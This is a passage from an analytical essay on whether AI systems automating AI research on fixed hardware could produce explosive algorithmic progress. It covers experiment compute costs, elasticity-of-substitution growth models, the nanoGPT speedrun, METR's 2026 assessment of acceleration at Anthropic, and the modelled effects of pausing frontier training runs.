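There must also be some size below which researchers can learn nothing about the frontier from a run. In the discussion of his note, Davidson gave a run with a billionth of the frontier run's compute as an example of one that might be too small. For a frontier run of 10^25 FLOP, that is 10^16 FLOP, or about half a minute on one H800 at 35% MFU. Yet Gundlach and colleagues found that the transformer outperformed the LSTM at 10^15 FLOP. They already knew which architecture had won, so their result shows that such small runs contained evidence of the transformer's advantage, but it doesn't show that researchers without hindsight would have known to trust that evidence.

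### Efficiency gains that don't reach experiments

The argument also depends on which kind of efficiency improves. In the formula, A is training efficiency. The number of AI researchers that a laboratory can run on its chips depends on inference efficiency, meaning how little compute a trained model needs to do a given amount of work. Improving one doesn't necessarily improve the other. Multi-query attention, for example, helps only with inference. Making a model half its compute-optimal size halves the compute per generated token, but takes 26% more training compute to reach the same loss.

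For image classifiers, training and inference efficiency improved at similar rates. Hernandez and Brown found that the compute needed to run a model at AlexNet's level fell 18-fold in five years, halving about every 15 months, compared with 16 months for training. They had very few data points for inference.

The estimates that Eth and Davidson collected for language models are further apart. The compute needed to train a model to a given performance halved about every eight months, while the price of running a model of a given quality halved about every 3.6 months. Eth and Davidson settled on six months for both. At the original rates, a year of progress would let a laboratory run ten times as many AI researchers on the same budget but only 2.8 times as many experiments. The difference in efficiency is probably smaller, because cheaper hardware and lower profit margins also lowered the price.

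In 2020, OpenAI thought that more efficient inference mattered mostly for economic reasons and much less for future research. Reinforcement learning has made that less true. In the run by Gill, Gogia and Guzmán, generating attempts took about 89% of the compute. Halving the compute per generated token would have cut the total by about 44%, so the same compute would have covered 1.8 times as many experiments of that kind. The same change would not have reduced the compute needed for a pretraining experiment on existing text.

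The number of experiments may also grow more slowly than A because some improvements depend on scale. The formula uses the value of A at the size of the experiment, which can be lower than at the frontier. If a new method reduces the compute needed by a factor of 2 at 10^25 FLOP but only 1.4 at 10^23, the laboratory in the example can run 1,400 experiments at fixed capability, not 2,000. A method that does worse than the old one in small runs saves no compute there, even if it is the best choice for the frontier run.

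Better data, by contrast, may help small experiments more than the frontier run, because data quality may matter less for larger models, as Patel and Han suggest. Researchers comparing two architectures can reuse the improved dataset and get the saving in every run without creating the data again.

Finally, Eth and Davidson themselves suggest that experiments at a fixed capability may become less useful as researchers run more of them. While compute was growing, researchers could look for algorithms at scales nobody had tried, and they may have found the easiest improvements at each new scale. On fixed hardware, there would be no new scales to explore. The laboratory could run twice as many experiments on models of the old capability, but the best ideas for those models might already be in use.

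This objection is weaker if the laboratory keeps training more capable models. Better algorithms then let it reach new levels of capability on the same chips, with the same number of operations per run. It would still face new problems that appear only in more capable models, such as how to train them on long tasks, but not problems that appear only in physically larger runs.

### The nanoGPT speedrun

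The nanoGPT speedrun, a public contest, is a direct example of an experiment that came to need less compute. Contributors train a small language model to a loss of 3.28 on FineWeb, a public collection of web text, as fast as they can on eight H100 GPUs. They started from the smallest version of GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters. According to METR's April 2026 analysis, 36 contributors set 77 records between May 2024 and March 2026 and reduced the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a factor of 31.

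At $2 per GPU-hour, the cost of one run fell from $12 to about 38 cents. In a day, the same eight GPUs could complete 32 runs with the original code and about 1,000 with the latest. The inverse-cost argument is right for an experiment that ends at a fixed loss.

Part of the speed-up came from using the hardware better, though, and that doesn't count towards A. METR doesn't give the split for the contest, but it cites two analyses of progress since OpenAI first trained GPT-2 in 2019. In both, the number of operations needed falls by about 1.6- to 1.7-fold a year, or roughly 30- to 40-fold over seven years. In one of them, Whitfill estimates that running time on the same hardware fell 707-fold. Most of the difference would have to come from faster processing, for example through number formats with fewer bits. Researchers with a fixed number of GPUs benefit from both kinds of gain, but processing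 can't get faster than the chips' peak rate.

The contest also bears on whether questions run out at a fixed capability. METR's researcher used Claude Code, an AI programming tool, to help classify the records by where each idea came from:

| Origin of the idea | Combined speed-up |
|---|---|
| Taken directly from existing papers or software | 6.7 times |
| Adapted from existing work | 3.0 times |
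| Invented in the contest | 1.6 times |

Most of the improvement therefore came from catching up with published research. Only one of the first 20 records, the one that introduced Muon, was based on a new idea, compared with a third of the later ones. Contributors were still finding new ideas after nearly two years on the same small task, but those ideas contributed modestly to the total improvement. This is consistent with the concern that easy improvements run out, although progress had not stopped.

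It's also unclear how much of the progress would help a frontier model. Muon did carry over to much larger models, but METR expects that some other tricks work only in small ones. A contest that rewards the fastest run at one small size gives contributors no reason to prefer methods that also work at larger sizes.

The contest also cannot show that cheaper experiments led to faster progress. The public history includes only the ideas that worked, so nobody knows how many runs each record took. The number of contributors and the supply of published ideas also changed. One of the four records credited partly to AI agents depended as much on careful checking as on cheap runs. An agent called Station noticed that the compiled code had been ignoring one of the settings, a bug that people had missed for months.

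Ho and Whitfill propose a more direct test. The organisers would randomly assign researchers compute budgets of different sizes and compare how much each group improved the algorithms. If groups with small budgets did nearly as well as those with large ones, compute would look like a weaker constraint. A second set of experiments would test how well methods found in small runs work in larger ones. Both could be done at moderate scale, but Ho and Whitfill acknowledge that checking the results at the frontier would require enough compute for a frontier run.

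## Research progress when the hardware is fixed

The cost of experiments matters most if AI systems take over AI research while the number of chips stays the same. Economists model this situation with an equation for how fast algorithmic efficiency, A, improves. Whitfill and Wu write it as:

dA/dt = θ × A^φ × F(K, L)^λ

The left side is the increase in A per unit of time. K is research compute, and L is cognitive labour from people or AI systems. F combines K and L into research effort, and θ sets the scale.

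The exponent λ, which is at most 1, accounts for the waste from working in parallel. If λ is 0.5, a hundred times the effort gives only ten times the progress. The exponent φ describes how the search for ideas changes as algorithms improve. Dividing both sides by A shows that the percentage growth rate is proportional to A^(φ − 1). If φ is 1, the same effort gives the same percentage improvement every year. If φ is 0.5, the same effort gives half the percentage improvement once A has quadrupled, because researchers have already found the easier ideas.

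Whitfill and Wu give F a constant elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one input replaces the other:

F(K, L) = [γ × K^ρ + (1 − γ) × L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here γ is the weight on compute. Doubling both inputs doubles F. If σ is above 1, enough labour can make up for any shortage of compute. If σ is below 1, the scarcer input limits F. If σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes K^γ × L^(1 − γ), which economists call Cobb-Douglas. More labour then always helps, but each addition helps less than the one before.

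### The ceiling

Suppose K stays at today's level and L grows without limit. If ρ is negative, L^ρ shrinks towards zero, and research effort approaches a ceiling of γ^(1/ρ) times its present level. With equal weights (γ = 0.5), the ceiling is 32 times today's level for ρ = −0.2 and about 6 times for ρ = −0.4. The table shows how quickly effort approaches the ceiling.

| ρ | σ | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times | 100,000 times | Ceiling |
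|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3.2 | 32 | 316 | None |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 3.0 | 18 | 66 | 1,024 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 20 | 32 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.5 | 5.7 |
| −1 | 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |

In his Forethought note on compute bottlenecks, Tom Davidson treats these numbers as the pace of software progress itself, which amounts to setting λ to 1. Lowering λ to 0.5 reduces the ceiling of 32 to 5.7 and the ceiling of 5.7 to 2.4.

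Davidson was answering an Epoch AI article that took σ = 0.7 from a 2014 study of US manufacturing by Oberfield and Raval. Epoch AI argued that at this value a software explosion would end before efficiency had improved tenfold. Davidson doubts that estimates from manufacturing are a good guide to automated research. In such studies the ratio of labour to capital typically changes by about a factor of two, while automated research could change the ratio of labour to compute by many orders of magnitude. The studies also measure the effect of more workers, not of smarter or faster ones. Over longer periods, estimates of σ tend to be closer to 1, perhaps because companies reorganise production around whichever input is plentiful. AI systems that think quickly might reorganise research in days or weeks.

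He also considers a ceiling below 10 implausible, because with unlimited researchers a laboratory could optimise every part of its software, design much better experiments and stop each one as soon as the result was clear. He therefore puts ρ most likely between −0.2 and 0. This is a judgement informed by conversations with AI researchers, and no data on AI research directly support it.

Davidson writes that, within that range, the choice of ρ makes little difference until labour has grown about 100,000-fold. In the table, it seems to matter sooner: with a thousand times the labour, research is 32 times as fast at ρ = 0 but only 10 times as fast at ρ = −0.2. In the note, he gave a 10–40% chance that effective training compute would grow at least 100,000-fold within a year on fixed hardware.

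### Whether progress keeps accelerating

A high ceiling doesn't guarantee that progress keeps accelerating, because ideas may get harder to find faster than research effort grows. Whitfill and Wu consider the case where an AI system can replace any human researcher. Cognitive labour, L, is then the number of human researchers plus the number of AI researchers that the laboratory's chips can run. On fixed chips, the number of AI researchers grows in proportion to A, so L soon does too.

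The equation then simplifies to dA/dt ∝ A^m, where m depends on φ, λ and F. Each doubling of A takes 2^(1 − m) times as long as the one before, which is 15% longer if m is 0.8 and 13% shorter if m is 1.2. If m is 1.2 and the next doubling takes a year, A reaches infinity in under eight years under the equation. Physical limits would intervene first, but economists call this pattern explosive growth, and it requires m to be above 1.

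The value of m depends on how the compute input to F changes as A grows. If the compute needed for an experiment is inversely proportional to A, as Davidson argued in an online discussion of Whitfill and Wu's paper, the relevant input is A × K. Both inputs then grow with A, so F does too, and m is φ + λ whatever the value of σ. Davidson noted that with λ at 1, any φ above zero would be enough for an explosion.

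If the experiments that matter must scale with the frontier training run, A cancels out and the compute term stays constant. With σ below 1, F then reaches its ceiling and m falls to φ. An explosion would require φ above 1, meaning that ideas get easier to find as algorithms improve. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible, because a fixed number of human researchers could then cause an explosion without AI.

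An intermediate case is also possible, in which the compute per experiment falls as A^(−κ), with κ between 0 and 1. Its condition interpolates between the two positions, and neither side proposed it in this form. The number of experiments grows as A^κ, more slowly than labour. With σ below 1, the slower input determines F in the long run, so F also grows as A^κ and m is φ + κλ. The table gives m for each case.

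| Compute per experiment | σ below 1 | σ equal to 1 | σ above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls in proportion to A | φ + λ | φ + λ | φ + λ |
| Does not fall | φ | φ + (1 − γ)λ | φ + λ |
| Falls as A^(−κ) | φ + κλ | φ + (1 − γ + γκ)λ | φ + λ |

If φ is 0.7, λ is 0.8 and σ is below 1, growth is explosive only when κ is above 0.375. A laboratory that uses part of a 30-fold efficiency gain to shrink its frontier run by a factor of three, and the rest to make the model more capable, has a κ of 0.32 for experiments at a fixed share of that run, which is slightly too low. A method that cuts compute by a factor of 2 at the frontier but 1.4 in runs a hundredth the size gives a κ of 0.49, which is high enough. If φ is only 0.4, κ has to be above 0.75, and both examples are too low. Nobody has measured κ, and it could change as algorithms improve.

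Progress can accelerate for a while without meeting these long-run conditions. With φ = 0.7 and λ = 0.8 as before, equal weights, ρ = −0.2 and no fall in the cost of experiments, m starts at 1.1 because labour still contributes half of any growth in F. That share shrinks as labour becomes more plentiful, and m drops below 1 once labour has grown about 13-fold. With ρ = −0.4, m drops below 1 before labour has grown fourfold.

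The conditions also assume that AI systems can do all the work of a human researcher. In the online discussion, Whitfill sketched a case in which they can do only a share s of it and people do the rest, with the two kinds of labour combined in Cobb-Douglas form. Labour then grows as A^s instead of A. With σ above 1, for example, the condition becomes φ + sλ > 1, so a larger s makes an explosion easier to reach.

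### Separate efficiencies for experiments and labour

Using a single A for both inputs ignores the difference between training efficiency and inference efficiency. When another participant in the discussion raised this, Davidson replied with a version that has two technologies, A_exp for experiments and A_cog for cognitive labour. With the exponent λ that Whitfill added, the equations are:

dA_exp/dt ∝ A_exp^φ_exp × F(A_exp × K_res, A_cog × K_inf)^λ

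dA_cog/dt ∝ A_cog^φ_cog × F(A_exp × K_res, A_cog × K_inf)^λ

K_res is the compute for experiments and K_inf is the compute for running AI researchers. Both stay fixed.

Whitfill found that when σ is above 1, this system explodes if either φ_exp + λ or φ_cog + λ is above 1, because the faster technology drives F. When σ is below 1, the slower technology limits F, so both sums must be above 1. Davidson noted one exception, that A_cog also explodes if φ_cog alone is above 1.

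Suppose λ is 0.7, φ_cog is 0.5 and φ_exp is 0.2. Then λ + φ is 1.2 for cognitive labour and 0.9 for experiments. The compute needed to run an AI researcher falls faster than the compute needed to run an experiment, and with σ below 1, F eventually grows only as fast as A_exp. Each doubling of A_exp then takes about 7% longer than the last, so progress slows even though a laboratory can run more and more AI researchers.

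Whitfill said this result updated his view. If both technologies have high enough returns, an explosion can happen even when compute and labour are poor substitutes. But the result depends on A_exp multiplying the number of useful experiments. If A cancels out of near-frontier experiments, F still has a ceiling.

### Estimating σ from laboratories' spending

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from the way companies responded to prices. Suppose chips become cheaper relative to researchers. A company that can easily substitute one for the other will buy a lot more compute per employee, and one that can't will barely change the ratio. If companies minimise their costs, the relationship is:

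ln(K/H) = σ × ln(w/r) + constant

Here H is the number of employees, w is the wage and r is the price of compute. If σ is 2, companies use about 2% more compute per employee when compute becomes 1% cheaper relative to labour.

The data consist of 27 observations, each for one company in one year, and cover OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. The first regression gave a σ of 2.58, which would make compute and labour strong substitutes. Whitfill and Wu then replaced compute with the number of near-frontier experiments a company could run, which in practice meant adding training compute to the regression. The estimate fell to −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in the model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without more experiments.

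The estimates differ so much because the two prices moved in opposite directions. Computation became much cheaper relative to wages, yet companies spent a growing share of their budgets on it, which suggests that they were substituting it for labour. A near-frontier experiment became more expensive because frontier runs grew faster than the price of computation fell. Companies that spend a growing share of their budgets on something as its price rises probably can't easily replace it with labour.

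| Sample or method | σ with raw compute | σ with near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Adjusted compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |

Whitfill and Wu describe these results as qualitatively similar, but the raw-compute estimate is less stable than that suggests. Adjusting compute prices lowers it to 0.89, which is not far enough below 1 to rule out a value of exactly 1. With equal weights, a value of 0.89 would cap research effort at roughly 300 times its present level. The estimate for 2020 onwards has a standard error of 0.67, so it is also compatible with values on either side of 1.

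The near-frontier estimate has a more basic problem. Whitfill and Wu assumed a constant ratio of research compute to training compute, so training compute appears on both sides of the second regression. This helps explain why training compute accounts for 98% of the variation, leaving mostly changes in headcount and prices to identify σ. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this estimate could be badly wrong if the true ratio changed much.

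The estimates of research compute are also doubtful. A critic calculated that their method implies OpenAI spent about $30 million on research compute over 2023 and 2024 combined, but the company is known to have spent at least $1 billion in 2024 alone. Whitfill replied that such an error doesn't bias σ if it is unrelated to prices, but agreed that it should make readers less confident in the result.

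Companies also may not have been minimising costs as the method requires. Another commenter guessed that Anthropic would gain more from doubling its researchers than from doubling its GPUs, yet it spends far more on GPUs. Hiring and training people quickly is difficult, cloud companies may supply compute as part of an investment deal, and a laboratory may buy chips partly to serve customers. Any of these could raise compute per employee for reasons unrelated to substitution in research.

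The inverse-cost argument undermines the raw-compute regression. If better algorithms make experiments cheaper, the price of a useful unit of research compute has fallen faster than the price of a GPU-hour. Whitfill accepted this point when a commenter raised it. Correcting for it leaves the near-frontier regression unchanged, because A cancels there.

Whitfill and Wu said that, if forced to choose, they would pick the near-frontier version, because adding training compute should not have changed the estimate if the raw-compute version were correct. They conceded that this reasoning is far from conclusive. The regressions are weak evidence for either value of σ and don't measure κ.

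### Estimating the returns to research

Even with σ known, φ and λ would still be uncertain. In their November 2025 article, Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill combine them into the returns to research:

r = λ / (1 − φ)

In this section's remaining formulas, r is this ratio, not the price of compute. It is 1 if doubling research effort eventually doubles A, and 2 if doubling effort eventually quadruples A. The condition φ + λ > 1 is the same as r > 1.

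Ho and Whitfill first measured research effort by the number of published papers, and their central estimates of r were above 1 for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. The uncertainty was large, and the estimates as a whole straddled 1, although the 90% interval for language models lay above it. They then measured effort by OpenAI's compute and staff since late 2022. Compute spending grew about 3.7-fold a year and headcount about 2.3-fold, while training efficiency across the field improved about threefold a year. With a weight of two thirds on compute, these rates give an r of about 0.96.

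That estimate applies to a period when compute was growing. When compute is fixed, only growth in labour contributes to progress, and labour has a weight of one third in the Cobb-Douglas form. Ho and Whitfill therefore divide r by three, which puts all their central estimates below 1.

Experiments that need less compute would not restore the missing two thirds, because including them would count the same gain twice. If experiments need less compute as A rises, that was already happening between 2022 and 2025. In that case, research effort grew faster than the compute budget over those years, and the same progress in A implies lower returns to effort. Repeating the calculation with A × K in place of K gives an r of about 0.58, still below 1.

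Under Cobb-Douglas, the inverse-cost argument doesn't change whether growth explodes if φ and λ are estimated from past data. The extra factor of A can move out of F and into A^φ, so an estimate of φ made with raw compute already includes it. The argument does matter when σ is below 1, because it removes the ceiling.

With the same growth in compute and staff, training efficiency would have had to improve more than 30-fold a year to meet the condition on fixed hardware. Epoch AI's later best guess of tenfold a year, which includes post-training, is below that rate, but its 80% interval extends to fiftyfold. The calculation also assumes that AI researchers become more numerous but not smarter, and the condition is easier to meet if they do become smarter.

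Ho and Whitfill are cautious about all these estimates. Counting papers on language models leaves out ideas from elsewhere, such as the residual connections used in transformers, which came from computer vision. Counting OpenAI's staff and compute leaves out academic research that the company used. They also knew only the average rate of efficiency gains, so they had to assume steady progress.

The growth equation is unrealistic at extreme values. If labour can substitute for compute, the equation implies that a large enough workforce could make unlimited progress almost immediately. In practice, researchers have to wait for experiments to finish, and some discoveries depend on earlier ones. The economist Phil Trammell has proposed a version that limits how fast A can rise from its current level, however much effort goes in, but this version is harder to estimate.

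For these reasons, Ho and Whitfill argue that new experiments would now be more useful than further analysis of old data. They propose randomly assigning compute budgets, which would show how progress changes with K without using prices or assuming that companies minimise their costs. They also propose tests across scales, which would provide evidence about κ.

They also want to know how much software progress comes from better data. If most of it does, they would consider an explosion less likely. Patel and Han's small models gained more from better data than from better recipes, but the split for frontier models is still unknown.

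### Evidence from Anthropic in 2026

By late 2026, AI systems were doing enough research that outsiders looked for an effect on the pace of progress. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

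The main evidence is the 1.9-fold speed-up in benchmark scores mentioned earlier, which has a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 under other reasonable analysis choices. The estimate falls to 1.4 when the calculation includes models from all developers. METR says this figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

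Anthropic's staff gave much higher estimates of their own productivity. In informal polls, users of its most capable internal model thought, on average, that they worked about 12 times as fast as they would without AI. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered this very weak evidence, partly because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company by the same factor.

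The two figures could both be right under the growth equation. With equal weights, fixed compute, λ = 1 and ρ = −0.4, multiplying labour by twelve speeds up progress by a factor of about 2.6. Under Cobb-Douglas the factor is 3.5, which is above METR's range. But the polls are too unreliable to measure labour, so this comparison can't determine ρ.

Not everyone accepts METR's tentative estimate that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, but K in the growth equation is research compute. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to buy them more compute for experiments. After allowing for this, he puts AI's share below half. He uses a formula proposed by Ryan Greenblatt:

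software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × (R&D compute)^0.45

By this formula, doubling the pace takes about 3.5 times as much labour or about 4.7 times as much compute, with the other held fixed. Anthropic's spending on training, research and internal use grew roughly fivefold between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026. Not all of that growth could have caused acceleration, because spending was already growing, and some growth is needed just to maintain the pace as ideas get harder to find. The figure also includes final runs and Anthropic's own use of Claude. Even so, the increase is large enough to make Tadepalli's objection plausible.

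METR saw no evidence that a shortage of ideas, training compute, experiment compute or data would stop further progress within 12 months. It has little confidence in this conclusion, and its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the investigation. Outsiders can't check the conclusion because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the redactions by saying that explaining exactly what drives the speed-up would give other developers a road map.

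The sceptics' claim is about what happens when a laboratory keeps adding researchers but not chips. The absence of a bottleneck at Anthropic doesn't refute this claim, since the company was adding chips quickly.

### Delaying a frontier run while research continues

Anthropic has also delayed its next frontier run while continuing to do smaller-scale experiments. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on November 30 that it had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes his explanation that the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Amodei expects the smaller-scale research to offset some of the delay but by no means all of it, according to *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (UA.News, 2026).

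The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects continued research to offset nearly all of a six-week delay. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) reports that the group's model gives a median delay of only 2 to 3 days in the arrival of dangerous capabilities, which Lifland thinks is a slight underestimate. Losing 2 to 3 days out of 42 means that progress towards those capabilities continues at about 93–95% of its normal pace during the delay. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial", but he is comparing it with the few months that separate the leading US companies. A delay can cost a company its lead in released models while barely slowing the research behind later ones.

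According to the growth equation, the effect is small because delaying a frontier run doesn't reduce K or L. Researchers keep their chips and their existing AI assistants, and chips reserved for the run may become available for experiments. The laboratory waits six more weeks for a better assistant, but algorithmic improvements made in the meantime can go into the run.

A forecast of this kind depends on how the model represents experiments. *Pseudocode for the model* describes one approach, in design notes for an earlier AI Futures simulation that is separate from the model behind the 2-to-3-day estimate. The simulation starts with a pool of 10,000 possible experiments, which differ in how long they take to design, program, run and analyze, and in how much they improve algorithmic efficiency. Ten research teams choose from the pool. A team with better taste compares more candidates before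 picking the one with the highest gain for the work involved.

Each team can run at most three experiments at once. When a team finishes analysing one, the simulation multiplies algorithmic efficiency by that experiment's gain. Better AI then speeds up design, programming and analysis. It doesn't make experiments run faster, though better monitoring can reduce how much of a run a team needs. Better algorithms therefore don't directly reduce the compute an experiment needs, so the simulation is closer to the sceptics' assumption than to Davidson's.

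Suppose every experiment takes four weeks of work and two weeks to run, and at most three can run at once. A team can work on one experiment while others run, so it finishes about one every four weeks. If AI makes the work almost instantaneous, the team can finish at most three experiments every two weeks, six times the original pace. This is close to the ceiling for ρ = −0.4, although it comes from running time and the cap on parallel runs rather than from an elasticity. According to the notes, the cap should probably rise over time, which would allow a faster pace.

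In this simulation, a successful experiment immediately raises the effective compute of the latest model, with no separate pretraining run. Pausing only pretraining would therefore cause no delay. A real laboratory has to train a new model before it benefits from most improvements to pretraining, so a simulation with this simplification would underestimate the delay caused by a pause.

Restricting who or what does the research has a larger modelled effect than delaying one training run. Amodei has proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using each new frontier model to improve later ones, and Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait. Lifland's group estimates that a 14-day wait, applied throughout the period of rapid progress, would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the group's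 latest model to estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126 days. These superintelligence delays are longer than the waits because slower research also postpones the models that would have sped up later research. They are still at most a few months because researchers can keep using the best model already in service, which is only slightly worse than the one they are waiting for.
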